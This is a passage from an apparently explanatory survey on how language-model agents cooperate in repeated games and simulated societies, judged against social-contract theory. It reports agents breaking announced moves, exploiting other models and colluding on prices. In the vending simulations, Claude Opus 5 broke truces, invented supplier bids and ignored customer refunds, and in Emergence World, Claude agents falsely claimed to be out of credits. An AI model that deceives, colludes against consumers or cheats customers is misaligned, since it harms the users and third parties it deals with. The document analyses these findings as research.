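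Small changes in the wording also matter. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by constants from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the incentives unchanged but changed how much the five models cooperated, sometimes in opposite directions. The effect also depended on the language of the prompt. At the smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found that agents tended to cooperate when the prompt covered several rounds and the game wasn't purely competitive, and that the results again depended on the prompt and the model.

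Some language models play repeated games very well. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered models in a tournament against 240 established strategies, and the models did about as well as the best strategies. They were rarely the first to defect, retaliated when provoked, and adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

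If recent models defect when defection pays, designers can try to change what pays. CoopEval compares four ways of doing this. Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning, which they counted as two models. Every model played with every other in four dilemmas:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma had the familiar payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
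- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both players get that amount. Otherwise the player with the lower price gets it plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to 2.
- In the trust game, one player can invest and the other can share the proceeds. If both cooperate, each gets 10. If the second player keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. If neither cooperates, each gets 4.
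- In the public goods game, three players can each keep a unit or contribute it. Contributions grow by half, and all three share the result equally.

Under repetition, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of playing another round. Under reputation, players changed partners each round and saw either a short record of the new partner's recent games or a long one that also covered the partner's earlier partners, their partners, and so on. Mediation let players hand their move to a third party whose plan everyone knew. Contracts made players pay each other depending on what they did. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

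Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in theory. If every player strictly prefers some combination of moves to any given Nash equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism can deliver the preferred payoffs in a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, where players would have reason to carry out their threats. Repetition and reputation need a high enough chance of another round, and the full guarantee for reputation also needs the long record. The proof uses the same kind of retaliation as the folk theorem's, with the original equilibrium as the punishment.

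Cooperation can require as little as an optional mediator. Suppose a mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If player B delegates, player A gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 by acting for itself. If B doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for A, which is the best A could do anyway. Delegating is therefore never worse for A and sometimes better.

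As with the folk theorem, bad equilibria remain, since everyone can still defect and reject every contract. In the table, a score of 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows scores after selection under the replicator dynamics.

| Mechanism | Six models in equal shares | After selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
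| Reputation, short record | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Reputation, long record | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts and mediation did best, but both need some enforcement. Someone has to collect the payments a contract requires, and the mediator has to move as it said it would. In CoopEval, the experimenters' software ensured both. Reputation needs only records that players can trust, and repetition needs no outside help, so their scores are better evidence of how agents behave without an enforcer.

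Reputation did badly partly because the models misused it. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all but the Gemini models defected 50 to 100 per cent of the time in the first round, before anyone had a record. Models even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners with no history. The long record did worse than the short one, although it contains what an agent needs to tell justified refusals from cheating. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the extra information may have become clutter, and that the models had no way to agree on a norm for judging each other. A different reputation system might do much better.

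Repetition supported cooperation about equally well in the Prisoner's Dilemma whether the chance of another round was 70, 80 or 90 per cent. The agents weren't necessarily wrong to ignore these differences, since the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation in this game whenever the chance of another round is above one half.

The models also didn't always cooperate even when cooperation was an equilibrium of the one-off game. Tewolde and colleagues included a stag hunt as a check, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to reach the better equilibrium.

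### Why selection has opposite effects

Without a mechanism, GPT-4o sometimes cooperated with models that defected. Its average payoff was −0.13, less than it would have got if everyone had defected, while its partners gained from exploiting it. As GPT-4o became rarer, the others lost these gains, and the average payoff fell to 0.021.

When games are repeated, models that sustain cooperation earn more from each other than defectors do, and this advantage grows as cooperators become more common. Mediation and contracts have a similar effect because they reward those who delegate or keep to the terms. GPT-4o did badly here too. In some cases it chose at random to "stay unpredictable", even after identifying delegation as the better choice.

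The scores after selection may not hold for other populations. The simulation began with equal shares of six models, and selection could make some of them more common but couldn't produce a new model designed to exploit the survivors. In repeated games, cooperation often needs a minimum number of cooperators to spread, so a population that started with more defectors might have produced different scores.

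### What contracts leave out

Even a perfectly enforced contract covers only what someone can observe. Suppose a contract already ensures that two agents take part in a project, which gives them 2 points each. Each agent can also choose to work hard, in which case it loses 1 point and the other gains 2. If both work hard, each gets 3, but each does better by slacking, whatever the other does. If nobody can observe effort, the contract can't reward it, so self-interested agents both slack and get 2 points each.

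In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) generalise this point. A contract must apply the same terms to situations it can't distinguish, even when the best action differs between them. They prove that if, in some of those situations, no efficient outcome is an equilibrium for self-interested agents, every contract with this limitation loses some of the possible gains. The result depends heavily on that assumption, which Huang and colleagues think real contracts usually satisfy.

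Five models played a Prisoner's Dilemma with hidden effort. Some were told to maximize their own payoff, others were told to maximize the group's total, and the rest were given neither instruction. The table shows how often, on average, the models reached the best joint outcome.

| Instruction | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
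| Neither | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Maximize the group's total | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

With enforced contracts, the selfish models usually met the terms that could be checked but slacked on effort. They cooperated 82 per cent of the time but reached the best outcome in only about 40 per cent of games. When effort wasn't part of the game, enforced contracts removed most of the gap between selfish and group-minded models.

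Huang and colleagues conclude that agents need to care about others' welfare as well as having good contracts. The success of the group-minded models is weak evidence for this, because the researchers had told them to pursue the measure used to judge them. The middle row is more surprising, because models with neither instruction mostly failed without a contract but did very well after negotiating an agreement that they knew nobody would enforce. Huang and colleagues estimate that four of the five models place almost no weight on others' welfare, but this estimate comes from games in which the models couldn't talk. When they could talk, the same models behaved more like Gauthier's constrained maximizers.

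Models also wrote bad contracts. In a simulated fishery, they often set catch limits far below what the fish stock could support and rarely revised them. When the fish reproduced at a known rate, agents gained less in total with enforced contracts than with no contract. Selfish agents still tried to exceed the limit in 28 per cent of rounds, although the software prevented it.

### Broken promises and exploited models

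Agents that keep their word are vulnerable to agents that don't. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others, and then chose its actual move. The agents were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

How often models broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 always did what it had announced in a game where the lowest effort determined everyone's reward, but broke 62 per cent of its announcements in one where somebody had to volunteer to take a loss. In the games with the most broken announcements, the model's private plan already differed from its announcement in more than 90 per cent of the breaches. The models wrote these plans because they were asked to, so the plans may not reveal what produced the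 behaviour.

Exploitation was worst in the diner's dilemma, where five people split a restaurant bill equally and each is tempted to order the expensive meal. Each diner's payoff is 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. One Llama agent among four GPT agents averaged 0.82, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, the Llama agent averaged 0.02 and the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten rounds.

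Shi and colleagues think Llama treated announcements as commitments while GPT and Claude didn't. But Llama may have been cooperating unconditionally. In all-Llama groups, the agents usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, so they weren't following one another's announcements. Either way, Llama kept cooperating with agents that had exploited it round after round.

GPT and Claude didn't exploit each other. At first both announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. Within a few rounds both were truthfully announcing the expensive meal, and their trust in each other rose. But they still didn't cooperate by ordering the cheap meal, so they still got only 2 each.

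Contracts can also produce unequal results. In CoopEval, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" to models that occasionally defected. Claude's score rose to about 0.80 after selection made those models rarer.

Training can make cooperation more selective. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small Qwen model with a method called Advantage Alignment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained model cooperated with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators, but defected against unconditional defectors. In a more complicated game about dividing goods, it also avoided exploitation by agents that had learned to pursue only their own rewards. But all these agents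 used the same underlying model, so the trained model didn't face a stronger one looking for weaknesses.

### Cooperating with something similar

Two copies of a model may make the same choice because they work the same way. If A is certain that B will choose whatever A does, A expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. More generally, suppose each agent believes that if it switches, the other will also switch with probability *b*. If both are cooperating, an agent that switches to defection expects *b* + 3(1 − *b*), or 3 − 2*b*. When *b* is above one half, this is less than the 2 it would get by continuing to cooperate.

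This reasoning is controversial, because A's choice doesn't cause B's. Under *evidential decision theory*, A should consider what its choice indicates about B's, while under *causal decision theory*, A should ignore this and defect. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when told how similar they are to their partner, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent.

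Six of nine models defected at 0 per cent similarity and had switched fully to cooperation by 60 to 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent but not at all at 100, and GPT-4o seemed to choose largely at random. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs rather than the other player's welfare.

The models were poor at judging whether a similarity score was informative. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing coin tosses or dice rolls, which carry no information about behaviour. Only two, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, mostly ignored it, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. Another agent could exploit this by reporting a false score, much as a faker copies a secret handshake. Models also tended to overestimate how similar they were to others after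 reading their reasoning. A model that cooperated with GPT-5.4 mini because it overestimated their similarity would get a payoff of 0.

### Playing and talking with people

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. The players knew whether they faced a machine, and after each round there was an 80 per cent chance of another. With the game's payoffs, permanent retaliation would sustain cooperation at any chance above 35 per cent.

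People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 per cent of rounds when they couldn't talk to it, and in 84 per cent when they could chat before the first round. Chatting before every round raised this only to 85 per cent. One conversation was probably enough because the model then behaved predictably. It cooperated in the first round at least nine times in ten, and when cooperation later broke down, the person had almost always defected first. GPT-5.2 defects in one-off dilemmas, so its cooperation seems to depend on the prospect of further rounds.

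Participants cooperated at least as much with the model as with other people. When they could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 points more with the model, though the difference faded in later games. The most common strategy was tit-for-tat against a person and unconditional cooperation against the model. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40 per cent of players cooperated unconditionally with the model, compared with 15 per cent with a person. They caution that it's hard to tell unconditional cooperators from conditional ones because cooperation so rarely broke down. Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time, so a model that had learned this could defect occasionally and often go unpunished.

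### Cooperation against outsiders

In all these games, cooperation benefits everyone who plays, but it can still harm people who don't. Suppose two sellers face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means keeping prices high. Compared with a price war, high prices gain each seller 1 point, but their customers lose 3 points in total. High prices are a Pareto improvement for the sellers, but they leave sellers and customers combined 1 point worse off. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) defines *collusion* as cooperation between parties at the expense of competitors, consumers or society.

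CoopEval's theorem also applies to collusion, because it depends only on the players' preferences. If every seller prefers high prices to a price war, repeated play or an enforceable contract can support high prices just as it supports cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude against their own users.

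Models have learned to collude without being told to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses experiments in which agents that set prices in repeated markets kept them above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. In their written reasoning, the agents often mentioned avoiding a price war, and they reacted to lower prices much as retaliators would. Small changes in the prompt changed prices considerably.

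Collusion is easier between agents that are alike in some ways. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of equally patient agents running the same model sustained high prices, while differences between agents generally weakened collusion. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one could strengthen collusion, because the larger one led on price and the smaller one followed. Requiring sellers to use different models therefore wouldn't reliably protect customers.

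Collusion has also appeared when agents could talk. The testing company Andon Labs has models run competing vending machines in a simulation. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* reports that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that its coordination had worked. In August the company described a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), it broke truces with its rivals, invented supplier bids and ignored refunds. Customers may gain when a cartel collapses, but this model also cheated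 them by ignoring refunds.

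## Do simulated societies of AI agents form social contracts?

Matrix games leave agents little room to invent rules, because researchers choose the possible moves in advance. Simulated societies give agents more room by placing them in an artificial world where they can produce, steal, trade, submit to one another or pass laws. Researchers then watch whether order develops, but it is hard to tell how much of that order came from the agents and how much the researchers built in.

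### A sovereign for learning programs

In *Escaping the State of Nature*, Long (2019) tried to build Hobbes's solution into reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. He thought such programs resemble people as Hobbes described them, because they are self-interested and work mechanically. He compared the state of nature to a stag hunt with the payoffs of the assurance game, except that mutual defection gives 1 instead of 2. With these payoffs, an agent should cooperate if it is more than 50 per cent sure that the other will.

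Ordinary learning programs often fail to reach lasting cooperation when defecting brings a short-term gain. Long put learning agents in a "Civilization Game" and added three mechanisms. Each agent took account of how its opponent was learning, the agents could vote by majority, and the vote could establish a sovereign that changed their rewards. The agents then learned to cooperate. This is evidence that Hobbes's remedy, a sovereign, can work on learning programs, but Long supplied that option, so the agents didn't have to think of it themselves.

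### Submission as a contract

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) instead used a language model, GPT-3.5, to run nine agents, and let a ruler emerge from fighting. Each agent starts with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and eats 1 unit of food a day. Every day an agent can farm, trade, rob or donate. Farming yields food equal to the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, so 10 units of land produce 5 units of food on average.

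The victim of a robbery can resist or concede. If it resists, the stronger side is only slightly more likely to win. An agent two standard deviations stronger than its opponent wins about 60 per cent of the time, which fits Hobbes's assumption that people are roughly equal. If the victim concedes, it permanently becomes the robber's subordinate. The robber may then take whatever it likes, and is supposed to protect the subordinate from everyone else.

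Dai and colleagues count each submission as a social contract and say that a commonwealth exists once everyone answers to one sovereign. Hobbes also thought that people who submit to a conqueror out of fear are bound by their promise. But submission in the simulation isn't a self-enforcing agreement, because the rules don't let a subordinate resist or leave.

All four runs with the standard settings ended with a single sovereign. In the run that Dai and colleagues plotted, this took 21 days. The table shows how the agents' behaviour changed, averaged over 85 runs with various settings.

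| Share of all actions | Before a sovereign | Under a sovereign |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robbery that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade | 13.2% | 22.8% |

The rules explain much of this. When a leader concedes, all its subordinates go with it, and groups never split. Nine agents therefore need only eight concessions to end up under one sovereign. Resistance had to fall because subordinates can't resist their superior, and robbery probably fell partly because the prompts limit whom subordinates may attack.

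The agents normally remembered the last 30 events they had taken part in. When they remembered only one day, a sovereign took more than 90 days on average to emerge. Dai and colleagues conclude that memory helps agents learn when to give in. But the agents read in their prompt that conceding makes sense only after many losses to the same robber, and they can't follow this advice if they forget their losses.

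The outcome also depended on how randomly the model chose its words. When Dai and colleagues restricted it to the more likely words, the agents only robbed and resisted. The prompts were meant to make the most likely answer also the most rational, so by this standard the more rational agents stayed at war, whereas Hobbes thought reason would lead people out of it. With almost no restriction, agents sometimes chose actions that didn't exist, such as "party" and "inherit".

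### A town that makes its own laws

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gives agents far more freedom. Ten agents live for 15 days in a town with more than 40 places and 120 tools for everything from writing blogs to setting buildings on fire. Each agent has a role, such as conflict mediator or resource strategist, and keeps records of events, its own reflections and its relationships. Agents constantly lose energy, and an agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, which agents earn by presenting their achievements and winning each other's votes.

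Agents can propose laws at the town hall. If 70 per cent support a proposal, the software carries it out, which may mean amending the constitution, adding a tool or removing an agent. The prompts describe violence and theft as crimes from the start.

Akkil and colleagues set up five worlds with the same roles and rules. Four worlds each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. A shorter account, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, gives the number of crimes in each world.

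| Model | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |

(Akkil and colleagues count only 237 crimes in the mixed world.)

The Grok world looked most like Hobbes's war of all against all. Within hours, agents were punching and robbing each other in retaliation, and all ten were dead within four days. But the survival rate is a poor measure of how peaceful a world was. All the Gemini agents survived despite committing the most crimes, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any and died within a week because they neglected to keep themselves alive.

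The Claude world looked most like a social contract. On the first day, its agents passed a dozen measures, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public claims must be testable. Over the run, 98 per cent of votes were in favour. That may overstate how much the agents agreed. A proposal passed as soon as six agents besides its proposer supported it, so agents who would have opposed it may never have voted.

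The Claude agents committed no violence or theft, but Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 deceptive messages in their world, more than in any other. In almost all of them, an agent that still had credits claimed to have run out and asked others for some.

In the mixed world, a Claude agent called Kade broke the rules only after a Gemini agent had burned down Kade's home twice. Kade's only crimes in 4,122 actions were threatening the arsonist once and stealing from it twice. Akkil and colleagues see this as "normative drift", in which an agent's conduct shifts towards the norms around it. Retaliation explains the crimes just as well, since a conditional cooperator would also have been peaceful until attacked.

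### Adding enforcement

Nothing in Emergence World automatically punished crime. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town on a smaller scale to see what enforcement would change. They couldn't get the original software, so they adjusted their version until its agents were about as violent as those in the Grok world. They then ran it 79 times, each time with ten Grok agents for two or three simulated days.

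The study compared two kinds of enforcement. Under prevention, the software blocked criminal actions before they took effect. Under deterrence, victims and witnesses could report a crime, and the criminal was punished if the report was proved. In some runs, proof came from a shared record in which every action had a digital signature. In others, the software accepted a report with a probability based on how often Australian police solve such crimes.

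Complete prevention stopped every crime, while five runs without enforcement had 191 crimes. Deterrence didn't reduce crime at first, with 267 crimes when proof was uncertain and 260 with the shared record. Few victims reported crimes because they had to walk to the police station. When agents could report from anywhere, 92 per cent of reports were proved with the shared record, compared with 42 per cent without it, and there were 118 crimes rather than 154.

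Punished agents typically committed their next crime within about an hour. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that punishment doesn't deter these agents as it deters people. But by their own rough calculation, the punishment was too small to deter a rational criminal. An agent gained 80 points of influence by threatening someone and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. Since victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, the expected loss was about 69 points even if every report was proven. Crime would have stopped being worthwhile only if agents had reported more than 38 per cent of it.

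One agent, Anchor, also committed 86 per cent of the crimes in the runs where agents could report from anywhere. Its role prompt instructs it to "manufacture productive conflict" and suggests physical confrontations, so it may have been following the prompt rather than ignoring its incentives.

In Emergence World, Grok agents committed crimes in 4.6 per cent of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4 per cent in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more peaceful neighbours restrained them. Anchor's role may also partly explain the difference, because in the mixed world Anchor ran on Gemini and no Grok agent had that role.

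In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations to test what happens when the enforcer cheats. An honest central host prevented all crime. A dishonest host let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them, and had innocent agents punished on 55 false reports. When each organisation checked every action for itself, the same attempts to cheat produced no crimes and no false convictions.

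This partly answers de Jasay's question about who controls the enforcer. A group can do without a trusted ruler if its members can check and block one another's actions. But Hyland-Wood and colleagues, not the agents, designed the system, and the agents had no way to attack it. Under the dishonest host, none of them proposed expelling an agent from the host's organisation, although they could have.

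### Rules that outlive their authors

In all these societies, the population stayed the same or shrank. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a society whose agents reproduce and die of old age. They live on a grid where energy is scarce, and they can gather it, give it away and talk to each other. They can also leave texts that later agents can read and change, so a norm or command can outlast the agent who wrote it.

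The grid starts with only agents and basic resources, and the agents have no common goal. In different runs, they developed cooperative norms, divided work and tried to set up governments. The study traces differences between runs to particular inventions and ways of organising.

This is a better setting than a fixed population for finding out whether rules last. But a written rule doesn't show that agents follow it when they would gain by breaking it. The study also uses a language model, called an "AI Anthropologist", to interpret what the agents do. The model may label something a government or a norm because the texts merely sound like one, so its labels need checking against the agents' actions.

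### Reasoning or repetition?

Language models have almost certainly learned about Hobbes from their training data, so a simulated society could follow his story because the model is reproducing it. This is especially likely in *Artificial Leviathan*, where the prompts use Hobbes's ideas of glory and violent death, instruct agents to rob when they run short of food, and describe them as under no ethical restraint. Farming would usually have fed everyone, so the initial war reflects these instructions more than scarcity.

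The agents in Emergence World also mostly turned their designers' ideas into laws. The original constitution already described stagnation as a breach of "the Social Contract" and required evidence for claims of progress. The agent that proposed the tax on inactivity had been prompted to seek an economy in which "doing nothing is expensive". These instructions don't explain everything, though, since different models produced very different societies from the same text.

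Li and Tao (2026) warn in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that believable conversation isn't evidence that agents make decisions as people do. They point out that small changes in wording, memory or the order agents act in can change the outcome, and that researchers often show a few striking runs without saying how much the results vary.

Runs with identical rules can vary enormously. In one set of five, Hyland-Wood and colleagues counted between 2 and 123 crimes per run. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each world several times and always saw the same broad pattern, but they report only one run of each. Because runs can vary this much, their contrast between no crimes and 683 is more believable than the smaller differences.

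Dai and colleagues found that changing how aggressive or greedy the prompts made the agents had little effect. They take this as a sign that the result is robust, but it could also mean that the agents followed the same script whatever character they were given. A better test would first make submission a clearly bad deal while keeping Hobbes's vocabulary, then restore the original payoffs and remove the vocabulary. Agents that reason about their situation should respond to the first change but not the second.

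### Do the agents have anything at stake?

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) raise a more general objection in *Same Method, Different Task*. Cooperation is only a problem for parties who could gain by acting against the group. Language models learn by predicting text, and someone who predicts what others will do doesn't bear the consequences. Downes and colleagues conclude that language-model agents are "predictors, not parties" and can describe a conflict of interest without having one.

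As evidence, they cite a study of the open model Llama-3-8B, which was more biased towards cooperation before its makers trained it to follow instructions than afterwards. This suggests that the bias came from the text the model had learned to predict, but the study tested only one model in one game.

They also ran an experiment with 540 agents from three model families. Groups of four drew materials from a common stock over eight periods. For some agents, the amounts they drew had no lasting consequences. Others began with a reserve of 50 units, lost 20 each period and dropped out if the reserve ran out. To last all eight periods, these agents had to draw an average of (8 × 20 − 50)/8 = 13.75 units per period.

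Lasting consequences changed the agents' plans in two of the three model families, yet 22 to 32 per cent of the agents with a reserve used it up. None of the 540 agents planned to take the maximum regardless of what the others did, whereas about 30 per cent of people free-ride in a related game. Downes and colleagues suspect that the agents were acting out a story about sharing.

The experiment can't establish this, as its researchers acknowledge. Every agent received whatever it requested, the stock could never collapse, and no agent's choice affected anyone else, so there was nothing to free-ride on. But the agents were told that a collapse would eliminate everyone, so some restraint was reasonable. Drawing too little to survive is harder to justify, but it could be a planning mistake.

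A defender could reply that game theory doesn't require agents to feel that anything is at stake. Skyrms's bacteria have no view of their own interests, and tit-for-tat is a few lines of code. An equilibrium depends only on how agents respond to payoffs. Some language models do respond to them, since they defect in one-off games and cooperate when another round is likely. Downes and colleagues accept that a model could in principle pursue a goal within a simulation without learning from the results.

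The defender can add that an agent bargaining for a person doesn't need interests of its own, because it can pursue the person's. This argument holds only if the agent pursues those interests reliably, and it might not if it follows a familiar story about cooperation instead.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to using these simulations to explain why people form societies. It doesn't rule out self-enforcing rules among AI agents, and it doesn't apply to Long's programs, which learned from the rewards they received in the game. Downes and colleagues propose training language models in a similar way, on games that mix common and conflicting interests. They predict that only agents trained like this will show a human-like mix of conditional cooperators, free riders and punishers, but they haven't tested this prediction.

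### What would count as a contract

To show that a contract had emerged, an experiment would have to start without one. The designers could leave out the constitution, the talk of crime and any role that calls for taxes or conflict, and see whether agents still make rules in most runs. The rules could be familiar, since people also borrow laws. But the agents would have to choose them because of the problems they face, and choose different ones when the problems change.

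The agents would also have to keep the rules when they would gain by breaking them. The Claude agents' peaceful record doesn't show that they would, because their training may have made them avoid violence whatever the others did. Researchers could test this by making theft profitable and hiding who committed it. If agents respect property only because others would retaliate, they should start stealing once nobody can identify the thief. If they still don't steal, their restraint comes from habit or principle, which may be more dependable than fear of retaliation but isn't an equilibrium of self-interested agents.

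Finally, the rules would have to survive the arrival of agents that had no part in making them, including some looking for others to exploit. Emergence World came close to testing this. The survivors in the mixed world approved a proposal to create a new member called Lux and published a letter welcoming it, but Lux never appeared. *TerraLingua* has new generations, but they are born into the society that made the rules. A harder test would add agents running a different model, a few at a time, and count how many arrive before the old members also stop following the rules.
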